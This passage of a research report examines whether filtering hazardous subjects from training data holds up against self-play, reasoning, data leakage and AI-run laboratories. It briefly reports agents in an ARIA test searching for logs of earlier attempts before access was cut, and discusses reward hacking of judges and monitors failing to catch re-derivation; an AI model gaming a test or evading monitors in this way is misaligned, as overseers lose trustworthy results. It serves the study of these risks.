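N is the size of the model, and the letters other than D_c and D_u are constants. D_c is the amount of what they call contingent information, meaning facts about a particular world, such as the name of a river. D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, found in many kinds of data. Self-play can increase D_u for as long as computing power is available, but it adds nothing to D_c, so the error never falls below a certain level. They write that facts about a particular world "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world".

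The formula explains more precisely why filtering worked better on biology facts than on hacking skill. A filter mainly reduces D_c for the chosen subject, and practice can't restore that unless it involves the subject itself. The part of an ability that depends on D_u doesn't require a corpus.

So far, these results cover only very small models. The largest had fewer than 25 million weights, less than a two-hundredth the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Natural data also played a minor part, because the team chose training settings by checking the error on web text and DNA. Models trained on artificial grammars did better than the self-play models on text and code, while the self-play models did better on images, music and speech.

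### The case for an era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, believe that learning from experience will overtake learning from human examples in most fields, as it did in Go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they argue that a system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from what people have written. They also argue that strong models have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve them.

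Synthetic data from a fixed procedure doesn't solve the problem, because a better model soon outgrows the procedure. Data from an agent's own actions improve as the agent does. Self-play kept AlphaZero improving this way, and Silver and Sutton see the same pattern in AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by interacting with a proof checker.

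Silver and Sutton also object to human judges, because if an expert scores an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can never find a plan better than the expert can recognise. They would base the score on consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or a material's measured strength for a research agent. In their example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing them against the world, which an agent that learns only from texts can't do.

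The older game-playing systems met the table's three conditions, but Silver and Sutton admit that these systems never moved from closed simulations to open-ended reality. They think agents can now do so because language models have supplied the breadth and agents can already use computers as people do. Both have since founded companies based on this idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's firm, valued at $5 billion, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods that worked for games. Sutton started Oak Lab in July 2026.

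### Objections

AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero don't show learning without human data, because AlphaProof began with human proofs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a pretrained model. Silver and Sutton don't really deny this, since they expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of independent learning. But pretraining uses a large amount of human data, and the contrast between Llama and Qwen suggests that the quality of pretraining determines how fast a model then learns from its own experience. The result from Cowsik and colleagues indicates that self-play could replace part of pretraining, but not the part that teaches facts.

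In many fields, answers also can't be checked. *SPADE* (2026) says that self-play is harder for language models because rewards are rare and the environment is open-ended language. One response is to have a model grade the answers, as in *J-Zero* (2026), which combines a challenger, a solver and a judge. Zhao and colleagues had avoided learned judges because a model in training may find ways to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well. Scores based on real-world outcomes have a similar weakness, since a health agent could lower somebody's resting heart rate without making them healthier. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the score when people show concern, but concede that this does not guarantee good behaviour.

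The third difficulty is that real trials are slow. AlphaZero played nearly 5 million games of chess an hour, while a drug trial takes months or years, and Silver and Sutton say this may naturally slow AI progress. Simulators would help only as far as they are accurate, and Sutton doubts that they can be. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, and reports that he considers synthetic data "a big mistake". If he is right, self-play in simulators will remain limited to the few subjects that can be simulated accurately, and agents will have to learn the rest slowly from real trials, perhaps with the help of automated laboratories.

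*图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a talk in Shanghai in which Sutton said that nobody can build his proposed design, OaK, straight away, and that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

### How much human text is left

Silver and Sutton chart reinforcement learning's rising share of the field's effort and computing, but they call the chart a sketch, and it contains no measurements. Public figures for the leading models of 2026 are scarce. According to the Allen Institute's timings, post-training took nine of about 56 days for Olmo 3, or 16%, which includes imitating example answers as well as reinforcement learning. Moonshot's heavier use of reinforcement learning in Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the expected trend, but the company gave no figures for its share of training.

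A small amount of human material can make all the later practice possible, so the share of examples that people wrote is a poor guide to where an ability came from. Counting examples makes the human share look much smaller. People wrote about one in a thousand of AlphaProof's proofs, and just one of the programs that *Absolute Zero* started from.

A useful test of filtering would measure how much of a hazardous ability remains after a developer removes the subject from the pretraining data and then runs full-scale reinforcement learning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* do not meet these conditions because they had no reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's two models do not because both started from K3.

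## Whether a model can work out a field missing from its training data

When O'Brien and colleagues announced *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, one reader replied that a filtered model might reason its way to the missing subject from the general physics, chemistry and biology it still knew. To prevent this, the reader argued, a developer would have to remove the general science as well or make the model worse at reasoning. The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this sort of invention, but thought stronger ones might not be.

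The objection needs three things to be true:

- The missing subject follows from the knowledge that the filter leaves in the corpus.
- The model can make the inference and arrive at the right answer.
- It does so with the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere, so a developer can't remove them without spoiling the model.

The evidence on all three comes from harmless fields such as geography, mathematics and the history of physics.

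### Facts to derive and facts to observe

Anyone who can multiply can work out that 17 × 23 is 391 without having read it. Reasoning alone can't give the year a particular town opened its first tram line, because the year could easily have been different and somebody had to record it. Much of science lies in between. The melting point of an alloy follows in principle from the laws of physics, but the calculation is often too hard, so metallurgists melt a sample. Books convey only part of a practical skill, such as a potter's ability to judge by eye and hand when clay is ready. A filter can remove the written part, but even a model trained on unfiltered data would lack the rest.

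Statistical theory draws a similar line. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala about why language models make things up. For arbitrary facts, such as the date of the tram line, what counts is how often each one occurs in the training data. The Good–Turing formula estimates how much the data miss:

missing share ≈ N₁ / N

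The share of further observations that will concern something new is about N₁/N, where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of facts that occur exactly once. If 1,000 observations include 200 such facts, that share is about 20%. Facts that follow a rule, such as sums, don't depend on these counts.

Discoveries fit neither group neatly, because scientists often make a bold guess and test it afterwards. The paper places discoveries on a small frontier of conjectures, with many more falsehoods beyond it, and argues that this frontier does not fully separate discoveries from fabrications. A model that guesses freely enough to fill in a removed subject will probably fill in errors as well, so someone has to check which guesses are right.

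How hard it is for a model to work out a missing field depends on the feedback it gets. Suppose a pottery glaze depends on ten choices with four plausible options each, which gives about a million (4¹⁰) combinations. A potter who can test each choice separately needs at most 30 trials. One who learns only whether the whole glaze worked may need hundreds of thousands. Reasoning also helps by ruling options out. If general chemistry ruled out two of the four options for each choice, only 1,024 combinations would remain.

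The objection that a model can work out a missing field is strongest in mathematics and programming, where most of the content follows from rules, and weakest for specific facts about organisms or materials. The filtered protein models fit this pattern, since they could not work out a missing viral family from the others.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave many that hint at it, so a model may not need to reason from first principles. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can combine such hints.

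In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction between known cities and five places with made-up names, such as "City 50337". One of the five was Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that no single statement revealed the answer. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, with no statements in the prompt and no room for step-by-step reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

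Other tasks hid a coin's bias, a mathematical function or the values of logical variables. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models saw the flips one at a time in training. The probabilities they stated were not very accurate, but the team could use them to tell the two kinds of coin apart in 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. The models could write down most of the simple functions but failed on many of the more complex ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both.

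The result is a problem for filtering because filters check documents or tokens one by one, and here no single document contained the fact. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later studied the same ability and found that models can use facts stated in earlier training to make sense of examples they see afterwards.

The experiment was easier than real reconstruction because each hidden place had about 5,000 hints in nearly the same form, whereas a real corpus would have a few hints scattered among irrelevant text. Three exact distances are enough to fix a point on a globe, but the team did not try to find the smallest number of hints that works. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do anything like this where safety was at stake. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement needs testing again.

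The model also already knew about Paris from pretraining, so once it had matched the new label to the city, it could answer the question about food. If a filter had removed every text on Paris, the distances would still have been enough to locate the missing city, but not to work out what people eat there.

### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers train models only on texts from before a certain year, which amounts to filtering out every later discovery. They can then test whether a model can make one of those discoveries itself. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

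*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张佳欣, 2026) summarises a report in Nature on the first attempts at this. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and described to it some phenomena that puzzled physicists at the time, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it got no further. Most of its answers failed, and the better ones imitated the language of old physics without working anything out.

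*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a more modest test. Its model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, so it should know nothing of digital computers. The researchers put a few Python programs in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each new programming problem. It solved far fewer problems than a matching model trained on the modern web, and every correct solution was a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, it saw a function that shifts each letter of a message by five places and wrote the function that undoes the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance on this task improves slowly but steadily with model size.

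*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in astronomy. A model with 110 million weights, trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, sometimes produced sentences about a moving Earth but never reasoned its way to a Sun-centred system. The sentences were probably chance recombinations of words, since a version without the special astronomy training produced them more often.

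In July 2026 the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obey Newton's laws, then checked whether it had learned the law of gravitation. According to 张, the model had learned a different, incorrect law for each system.

One explanation is that language models lack one of the three kinds of reasoning described by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case to predict a result, induction finds a rule from many cases and results, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain what people have seen. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but structurally incapable of abduction. Einstein needed abduction to reach his axioms, because he had too few observations for induction and deduction starts from axioms.

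These results are less reassuring for developers than they seem. The date-limited models were small, and much of their training text came from faulty scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from machine-transcribed old books as from versions typed by people, or 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. A frontier model with one field removed would still have modern mathematics, modern methods and all the neighbouring sciences. Its task would also be easier, because a person who wants a filtered subject back already knows what is missing and can ask for it, whereas Einstein had to decide which oddity was worth explaining.

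### How later knowledge gets in

A date-limited model's success would mean little if its training data contained the answer, and keeping later knowledge out has proved hard. The 13-billion-weight model from Levine and colleagues can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. An earlier version could list laws that President Roosevelt signed in 1933 and 1935. The team had screened the corpus with a classifier for anachronistic phrases. Later knowledge leaks in through misdated modern documents and through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

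Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured the leakage in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. They then asked it and several other date-limited models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows the share of events each model described correctly, whether or not it got the year right.

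| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (Levine and colleagues) | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

A leak rate below 1% partly reflects how little these models can recall of anything. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events it was supposed to have learned. A model with better recall would probably reveal more leaks.

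Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journal dates in library catalogues. A catalogue may date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 passed the filter.

Further training is another way in. Developers commonly turn a model into an assistant by training it on answers from a modern model. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer y only if

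every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in a source passage p from before 1913, and A is a short list of function words such as "the". Hla's GPT-1900, by contrast, learned from answers that a modern model had written freely. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* also discloses that the standard base model had seen some data from after 1900, and describes a cleaner replacement.

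Unwanted texts are harder to keep out with a safety filter than with a date filter. A date is about the simplest label a document can have, and date filters still let later texts through. Whether a text helps with a hazardous subject is much vaguer. Leaks also affect a test of re-derivation more than a test of general knowledge, because a single passage that states the missing result can let the model recall it instead of deriving it.

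### Recall that looks like discovery

Today's best models don't have the weakness of the date-limited ones, but they were trained on text about the discoveries, so researchers disguise the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restated landmark results as puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model would have to rebuild the solution.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply when the real names in a problem are replaced. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of an open-weight model with 20 billion weights on three historical episodes and two invented ones, with twelve trials each. The model had to pick which of two candidate theories had reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein did when he dropped the idea of an aether that carries light. It chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names in place, but only 48% of the time with every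 name replaced, which is about what guessing would give.

With the names disguised, the model still got the relativity episode right every time, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable as relativity whatever the symbols are called. On the other disguised trials it scored about 35% (17 of 48). It had looked competent when the names were visible, though these results come from one fairly small model and a handful of cases.

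Another approach tests models on work published after their training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with 30 research papers and found that agents faltered on the later ones. Publication dates only approximate what a model has seen, and some cutoff dates were estimates. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts an answer in such a test as leaked only if it contains the exact name of something released after the cutoff that the model could not have invented independently. This rule avoids flagging answers the model worked out itself, but it would miss a model that had learned a method without its name.

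A model can't recall an invented science from its training data, because nobody has written about it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests a model's reasoning in an unfamiliar physics in four stages: induction, formulation, prediction and review. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes an experiment that gave agents up to 24 hours to investigate five simulated worlds, each with about five made-up laws and three to six instruments. In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three laws.

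ARIA scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so this is the best evidence that models can work out rules that no text contains. The agents did it by running experiments, though, on simulated instruments that returned results immediately. ARIA also counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on an agent's account of an unfamiliar science. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting, until ARIA cut off access.

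### Removing a result and everything that leads to it

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes an almost direct test of the objection but ran no experiment. A researcher picks a result T, such as a theorem, and makes a model unlearn both T and its "forget-closure", which contains every statement and paraphrase of T, the intermediate lemmas, and any chain of facts from which T follows. The model then has to derive T again using permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or a hidden set of software tests checks the result. One suggested target is a standard method for finding a word in a long text.

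Yang's test depends on unlearning that removes knowledge. The methods that Deeb and Roger tested mostly hid it, so a model that passed might have recovered the hidden knowledge instead of working out the field. Testing a model pretrained without F(T) would give clearer evidence but cost much more.

F(T) also has no natural boundary. If T follows from the axioms, then the axioms and every intermediate result lead to T. A researcher has to choose where to stop, and the wider the boundary, the more ordinary mathematics the model loses. A developer who wants to keep a derivable subject out of a model has the same problem, which supports the objection's claim that the useful abilities and the unwanted ones are the same. According to Jerry Wei, Anthropic ran into this difficulty with biology and chemistry.

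The boundary between what to remove and what to keep is easier to draw for observed facts. If developers remove every text that mentions the date of a tram line, the model loses hardly anything else.

### A disputed enzyme system

When an AI system produces something new, outsiders may be unable to tell where it came from. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. According to a CNN report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team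 had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see those transcripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes the dispute.

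The published result would look the same whether the agents found the system unaided, had some knowledge of the Copenhagen work, or had a scientist point them in the right direction. The two groups could have found it independently, because both were studying what evolution had already produced. To tell which happened, an independent reviewer would need the record of Claude's training data, the instructions people gave the agents, and the search logs.

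Even on Anthropic's account, the case is weak evidence for the reconstruction objection. The agents found a pattern in DNA that other people had already sequenced, rather than deriving biology from general principles. But the case does point to a gap in filtering. Researchers routinely put unpublished results into conversations with AI systems, and if a company trains on those conversations, no filter on the original pretraining data will have screened them.

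### Proofs of long-open problems

Mathematics is a cleaner case, because a model can't have read a proof that nobody had found. In 2026 AI systems settled several problems that had been open for decades. In May, for instance, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan, whose orbit experiment had gone badly for the model, called this real conceptual progress. The system introduced some small new abstractions rather than only searching by brute force. He added that, unlike Einstein's leap, it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

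These proofs show that models can now carry out long derivations that experts had failed to find, so nobody can rely on a missing field being too hard for them to infer. That is a large change since 2025, when the reader who raised the objection could still describe models as bad at innovation. But the systems had the field's whole literature to work with, which a filter would have taken away. Nobody seems to have tested how well a model proves theorems in a branch of mathematics that was removed from its training data.

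Proofs also have an advantage over experimental results, because a proof checker can verify them. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are right once in 1,000 tries. In 5,000 tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 99%. A proof checker picks out the correct attempts, so even a very unreliable model can solve the problem. Without a checker, the user has 5,000 answers, of which about five are right, and no way to recognise them. The historian Benjamin Breen makes the same point in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), where he writes that what matters most is whether somebody can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution.

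In an experimental field, someone has to run a trial to check an answer. AlphaZero taught itself chess using an exact simulator and many quick attempts, and experimental fields mostly lack both. Many of the facts are also contingent, so no model, however capable, could prove how a particular enzyme behaves in a particular cell. An agent that can run a laboratory may close some of this gap, but it does so by making new observations. The success in mathematics therefore carries over to the parts of a science that can be derived, such as calculations and models, and much less to the rest.

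### The cost of working it out

Defenders of filtering can argue that it is worthwhile even if a strong model might rebuild part of the missing subject, because deriving something takes a model longer than remembering it, leads to more mistakes, and leaves a longer trail that a monitor could notice. The argument is reasonable, but most of the evidence needed to support it does not exist yet.

Time is the easiest part to measure. With a filtered model and an unfiltered twin, researchers could give both the same questions on a harmless removed subject, let them reason at length without a search tool, and compute

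slowdown from re-derivation = T_filtered / T_unfiltered

where T is the amount of reasoning, in tokens, that a model needs to reach a given score. The reply gains support if the ratio is large and stays large as the models grow. If it shrinks with each generation, filtering buys less and less. *Deep Ignorance* can't settle this, because its models answered without any reasoning beforehand and were too weak to have derived much anyway.

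Time may also be little obstacle when agents work in parallel. The enzyme search took up to about 20,000 agent-hours (950 agents × 21 hours) but finished in less than a day. If agents share a memory, they may need to do such work only once.

To show that errors matter, researchers would have to count false claims as well as true ones and record how confidently each is worded. A filtered model might work out 60% of a subject and correctly indicate which parts are right, or it might mix that 60% with plausible mistakes. The mistakes would mislead a user who couldn't check the answers, but a user with a laboratory could eventually identify them.

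The argument that developers would detect re-derivation is harder to defend. A company that runs its own model could test its monitors by planting re-derivation attempts on a harmless subject among ordinary sessions, then measuring how many attempts the monitors catch and how many innocent sessions they flag. False alarms might be common, because legitimate researchers also pay for long scientific reasoning. The argument fails almost entirely for open-weight models, because they run on other people's computers, where the developer can't see the reasoning.

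## AI systems that run their own laboratory experiments

An agent that cannot work out a missing fact by reasoning may be able to measure it. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next one. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that predate today's language models, such as Eve, which screened possible drugs, and ARES, which learned to grow carbon nanotubes at a target rate. A language model adds general knowledge of science to this loop and can read an instrument's manual. It can also use the results to learn facts that nobody has written down, which filtering text cannot remove.

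### One round of the loop

Let Dₙ be all the results the laboratory has after n experiments. Each new experiment adds one:

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ ∪ {(xₙ, yₙ)}, where yₙ = f(x′ₙ) + εₙ

xₙ is the experiment that the software orders, and x′ₙ is what the robots actually do, which may differ if a thick liquid sticks to a nozzle, for example. The function f is the true response of the material, εₙ is measurement error, and yₙ is the recorded result. Xu and colleagues stress the difference between the ordered, actual and recorded experiment because a poor result can come from a bad idea, a robot error or a faulty instrument. The results are part of the agent's saved state, so it can learn from them without any change to its weights.

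Conventional software often picks the next experiment by a score:

score(x) = μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

μ is the predicted result, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and κ sets how much the search values exploring. Suppose mixture A has a predicted yield of 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and mixture B has 2.8 with 0.5. With κ = 1, A scores 3.1 and B scores 3.3, so the laboratory tests B, which might turn out much better than expected. A language model does without an explicit formula. It reads the table of results, writes down what it thinks is going on, and proposes the next batch.

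### Coscientist and the A-Lab

Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, an early system of this kind, in December 2023. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 web search, a robot's documentation and the ability to run code, and asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon-based molecules. GPT-4 planned the reactions and wrote the robot's instructions, while people moved the plates between machines. When it used the wrong command for a heating device and the command failed, it consulted the manual and corrected itself, filling a gap in its knowledge partly by reading and partly by trial and error.

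The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California also dates from 2023 and makes inorganic powders. According to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), it starts from physical calculations of which compounds should be stable. Models trained on the scientific literature suggest recipes, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and software identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. If a recipe fails, the system proposes a better one.

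The A-Lab's developers announced dozens of new compounds after 17 days. In 2024 a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London replied that the A-Lab had not made any new material. They argued that the X-ray analysis was poor, and that many of the products were known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had given each element its own positions. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a correction that the A-Lab's developers published in Nature in 2026.

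The robots had made something in nearly every disputed case, so the dispute was mostly about whether the products had been identified correctly. The system learns from its own measurements, so if the software misidentifies a product, the next recipe builds on the mistake. The dispute also matters for how well laboratory experiments can replace texts missing from the training data, since making a compound that is already in the literature is a much weaker result than finding a new one.

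### Cheaper protein from GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

The best-documented recent example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company with a laboratory that customers can operate remotely. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make protein without living cells. The method mixes the working parts of burst bacteria with DNA and about twenty other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a light sensor can measure how much a mixture has produced.

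GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 mixtures in four copies. A program rejected any design the robots could not execute, and the team asked for twice as many designs as needed because some always failed the check. The robots filled the plates, left them for about 20 hours and returned the measurements to GPT-5. The work took six rounds over six months.

| Round | Plates | What changed |
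|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no results or examples to work from |
| 2 | 32 | It had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | It could use some of the extra ingredients it had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | It got a web browser, a computer, the best earlier paper and fuller data, and staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | The team selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning |

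The measure of success was cost per gram of protein, the cost of a litre of mixture divided by its yield. The best earlier recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams, or $698 per gram. GPT-5's best cost $422 per gram and yielded 3.04 grams, which implies about $1,280 a litre. Its mixture was about a quarter cheaper and yielded about a quarter more protein. The comparison relies on the earlier group's published figures, so some of the gap may come from differences between laboratories.

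Performance jumped in round 4, when GPT-5 gained access to the earlier paper and the web. The staff also improved the materials at that point, so it is unclear how much the reading contributed. Before round 4, GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients behind the earlier paper's savings, perhaps because of older literature in its training data. From round 4 on, the loop combined knowledge from training, published sources and new experimental results.

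OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a standard laboratory technique 79 times more efficient. OpenAI ran the test over several rounds with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up.

### Knowledge that was never in a corpus

Ginkgo's robots produced almost 150,000 data points, and most of the mixtures they tested were worse than the best earlier recipe. Scientific papers rarely list failures in such detail, so even a model trained on every published paper would lack this record, which can help later researchers see what to avoid.

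Some of the loop's results were specific to the equipment. Two of the best mixtures each yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, but in the 384-well plates one yielded 0.29 and the other 0.72. Oxygen reaches the liquid less easily in the narrow wells, and some mixtures tolerate this better than others. A reader could learn about the oxygen problem from a general textbook, but not which of two new mixtures would yield more on that plate.

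The loop also produced some practical know-how of the kind an experienced technician has about her own machines and would probably never publish. In its notes on the first round, GPT-5 flagged the large differences between copies of the same mixture as a problem. Ginkgo's staff then found by hand that certain solutions formed solids or dispensed poorly, and adjusted them.

Screening experimental results before they reach the model, as a developer might screen notes, would be difficult with the classifiers described in earlier sections. Those classifiers look for words and topics, which a table of well numbers and light readings doesn't contain. Checking the agent's orders would be more practical. Ginkgo's checking program did this for a different purpose, allowing only ingredients on an approved list. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additions to that list, and people decided which to buy. It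 also requested various enzymes, but no supplier sold most of them.

Smith and colleagues add that the loop produced enough data for reinforcement learning. If a company used the data to train the model this way, the results would move from the agent's files into the model's weights, and the next version would start with them.

### Slow trials, noise and hands

Physical trials are slow, and Ginkgo's laboratory tested only about 36,000 mixtures in six months. Twenty ingredients at three levels each would allow about 3.5 billion mixtures, so the robots could try only roughly one in 100,000. The model's initial knowledge matters a great deal because it determines which mixtures the robots try. Filtering out some of that knowledge should therefore slow a self-driving laboratory, though perhaps less with each round of results.

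Noise makes each trial less informative. If copies of one mixture typically vary by a share v of their average, the average of n copies has an error of about

v / √n

In the first round, the variation between copies of the same mixture was above 40% on some plates. After the staff's repairs, the median was 17%. With four copies, that gives an error of about 8.5% for one mixture and 12% for the difference between two, so two similar mixtures must differ by roughly 24% for the gap to be unlikely to be chance. With 40% variation, they would have to differ by about 55%. Picking the best of thousands of noisy results also favours lucky ones, so the team retested the leading mixtures in larger vessels.

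The loop depended on people more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots, prepared the solutions, loaded the machines and made the cell extract. GPT-5 made few errors. Two of its 480 plates had serious design flaws, including one in which a unit conversion error left every well with only two ingredients. OpenAI says in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators.

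The task also suited robots unusually well, because the protein glows and a single number measures success. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Smith and colleagues say that materials and supplies, not salaries, make up most of such a laboratory's costs, so every additional round adds to the bill. Inorganic chemistry is harder to automate, according to *Generative design of inorganic materials*, because it often requires high temperatures and several stages of processing.

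### Proteins from a general-purpose model

Until recently, designing a protein that binds to a chosen target, as many medicines do, took a specialised model trained on protein structures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target, a model proposed how the new protein might fit the target, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would support that fit.

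The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results of the laboratory tests, which OpenAI ran with the protein company Onava. Of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. Specialised models helped GPT-6.2 by supplying the amino-acid sequences and choosing which candidates to test. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies, and 70% of 182 new sequences for one type and 66% of 272 for another still bound. Those tasks are easier because they start from a protein that works.

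RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, but on a different set of targets, so the comparison with 11% is rough. A rate of 11% is still useful in practice. If every design had the same independent chance of success, a laboratory would need to test about 20 designs for a 90% chance of at least one hit, compared with about 11 at RFdiffusion's rate. OpenAI's latest internal model beat RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer-only test, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the criteria against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed that advantage in a laboratory.

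This tested designs rather than a closed loop, but it weakens the assumption that filtering specialised biological models is enough. Maiwald and colleagues showed that a protein model trained without viral sequences loses ability on viral proteins. If general-purpose models can do a growing part of the same design work with code and reasoning, developers also have to consider what those models learned from training data far more varied than a protein database.

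### 153 novices in a real laboratory

Most tests of AI in biology use written questions, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the web, and 76 to use the web alone. It switched off the safety classifiers that could have blocked the models' answers. Participants worked alone on five tasks, such as accurate pipetting and keeping human cells alive, that stand in for dual-use work with viruses.

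The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The trial's design assumed much higher rates, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the data are consistent with AI multiplying the chance of success by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

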